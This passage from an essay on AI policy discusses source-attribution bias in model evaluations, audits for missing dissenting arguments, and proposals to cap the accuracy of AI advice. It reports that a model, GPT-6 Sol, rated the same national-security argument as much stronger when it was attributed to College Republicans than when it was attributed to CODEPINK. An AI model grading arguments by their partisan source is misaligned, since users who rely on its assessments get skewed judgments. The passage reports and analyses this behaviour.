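Loi reports that naming an argument's source can change how strong a model rates it. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument about AI policy a strength of 0.64 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to College Republicans, but 0.36 when the prompt attributed the same text to CODEPINK, an anti-war group. For a civil-rights argument, the scores were nearly the same, at 0.72 and 0.74. Hiding the source would remove this effect, but Loi thinks it would also discard useful evidence, such as the fact that a group is arguing against its own interests. He proposes explicit, public rules for when a model should consider the source, which critics could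 then challenge.

Outside auditors could also look for missing arguments. They could collect objections from specialists who disagree with the prevailing view, then check how often an AI's answers to ordinary questions include them. This would be expensive, and someone would have to decide which dissenters to include. But it would reveal missing objections, and developers could correct the omissions for millions of users at once.

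### Limiting the accuracy of advice

The most drastic proposal follows from the model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which good personal advice discourages people from learning. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary, governments would first impose a temporary moratorium on AI agents until public knowledge had recovered past its tipping point, and then permanently cap the accuracy of AI advice.

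If a cap reduced the accuracy of medical advice from 95 to 85 per cent, a million patients would get 100,000 more wrong recommendations. These patients would suffer now for the sake of knowledge that might help others later. The benefit depends on how much people reduce their effort when advice improves, which nobody has measured. Regulators would also struggle to define accuracy across every subject, or to stop people from downloading a more accurate open-weight model.

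A cap on the accuracy of AI advice might not make people's mistakes more independent. In the economists' model, AI advice concerns each person's own circumstances, so one person's bad advice is little evidence about the quality of another's. But a deliberately weakened chatbot could make the same mistake for everyone who asked a similar question. People would then share more errors, unless enough of them checked the advice because it was poorer.

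The same model supports a policy with much smaller drawbacks, which is to use public forums, professional networks and open repositories to collect and share what individuals learn. According to the summary, this reduces the risk of collapse and unambiguously makes people better off. For example, a medical body could pay doctors to write up cases in which an AI system's advice proved wrong, and publish the reports where other doctors and developers could check them.
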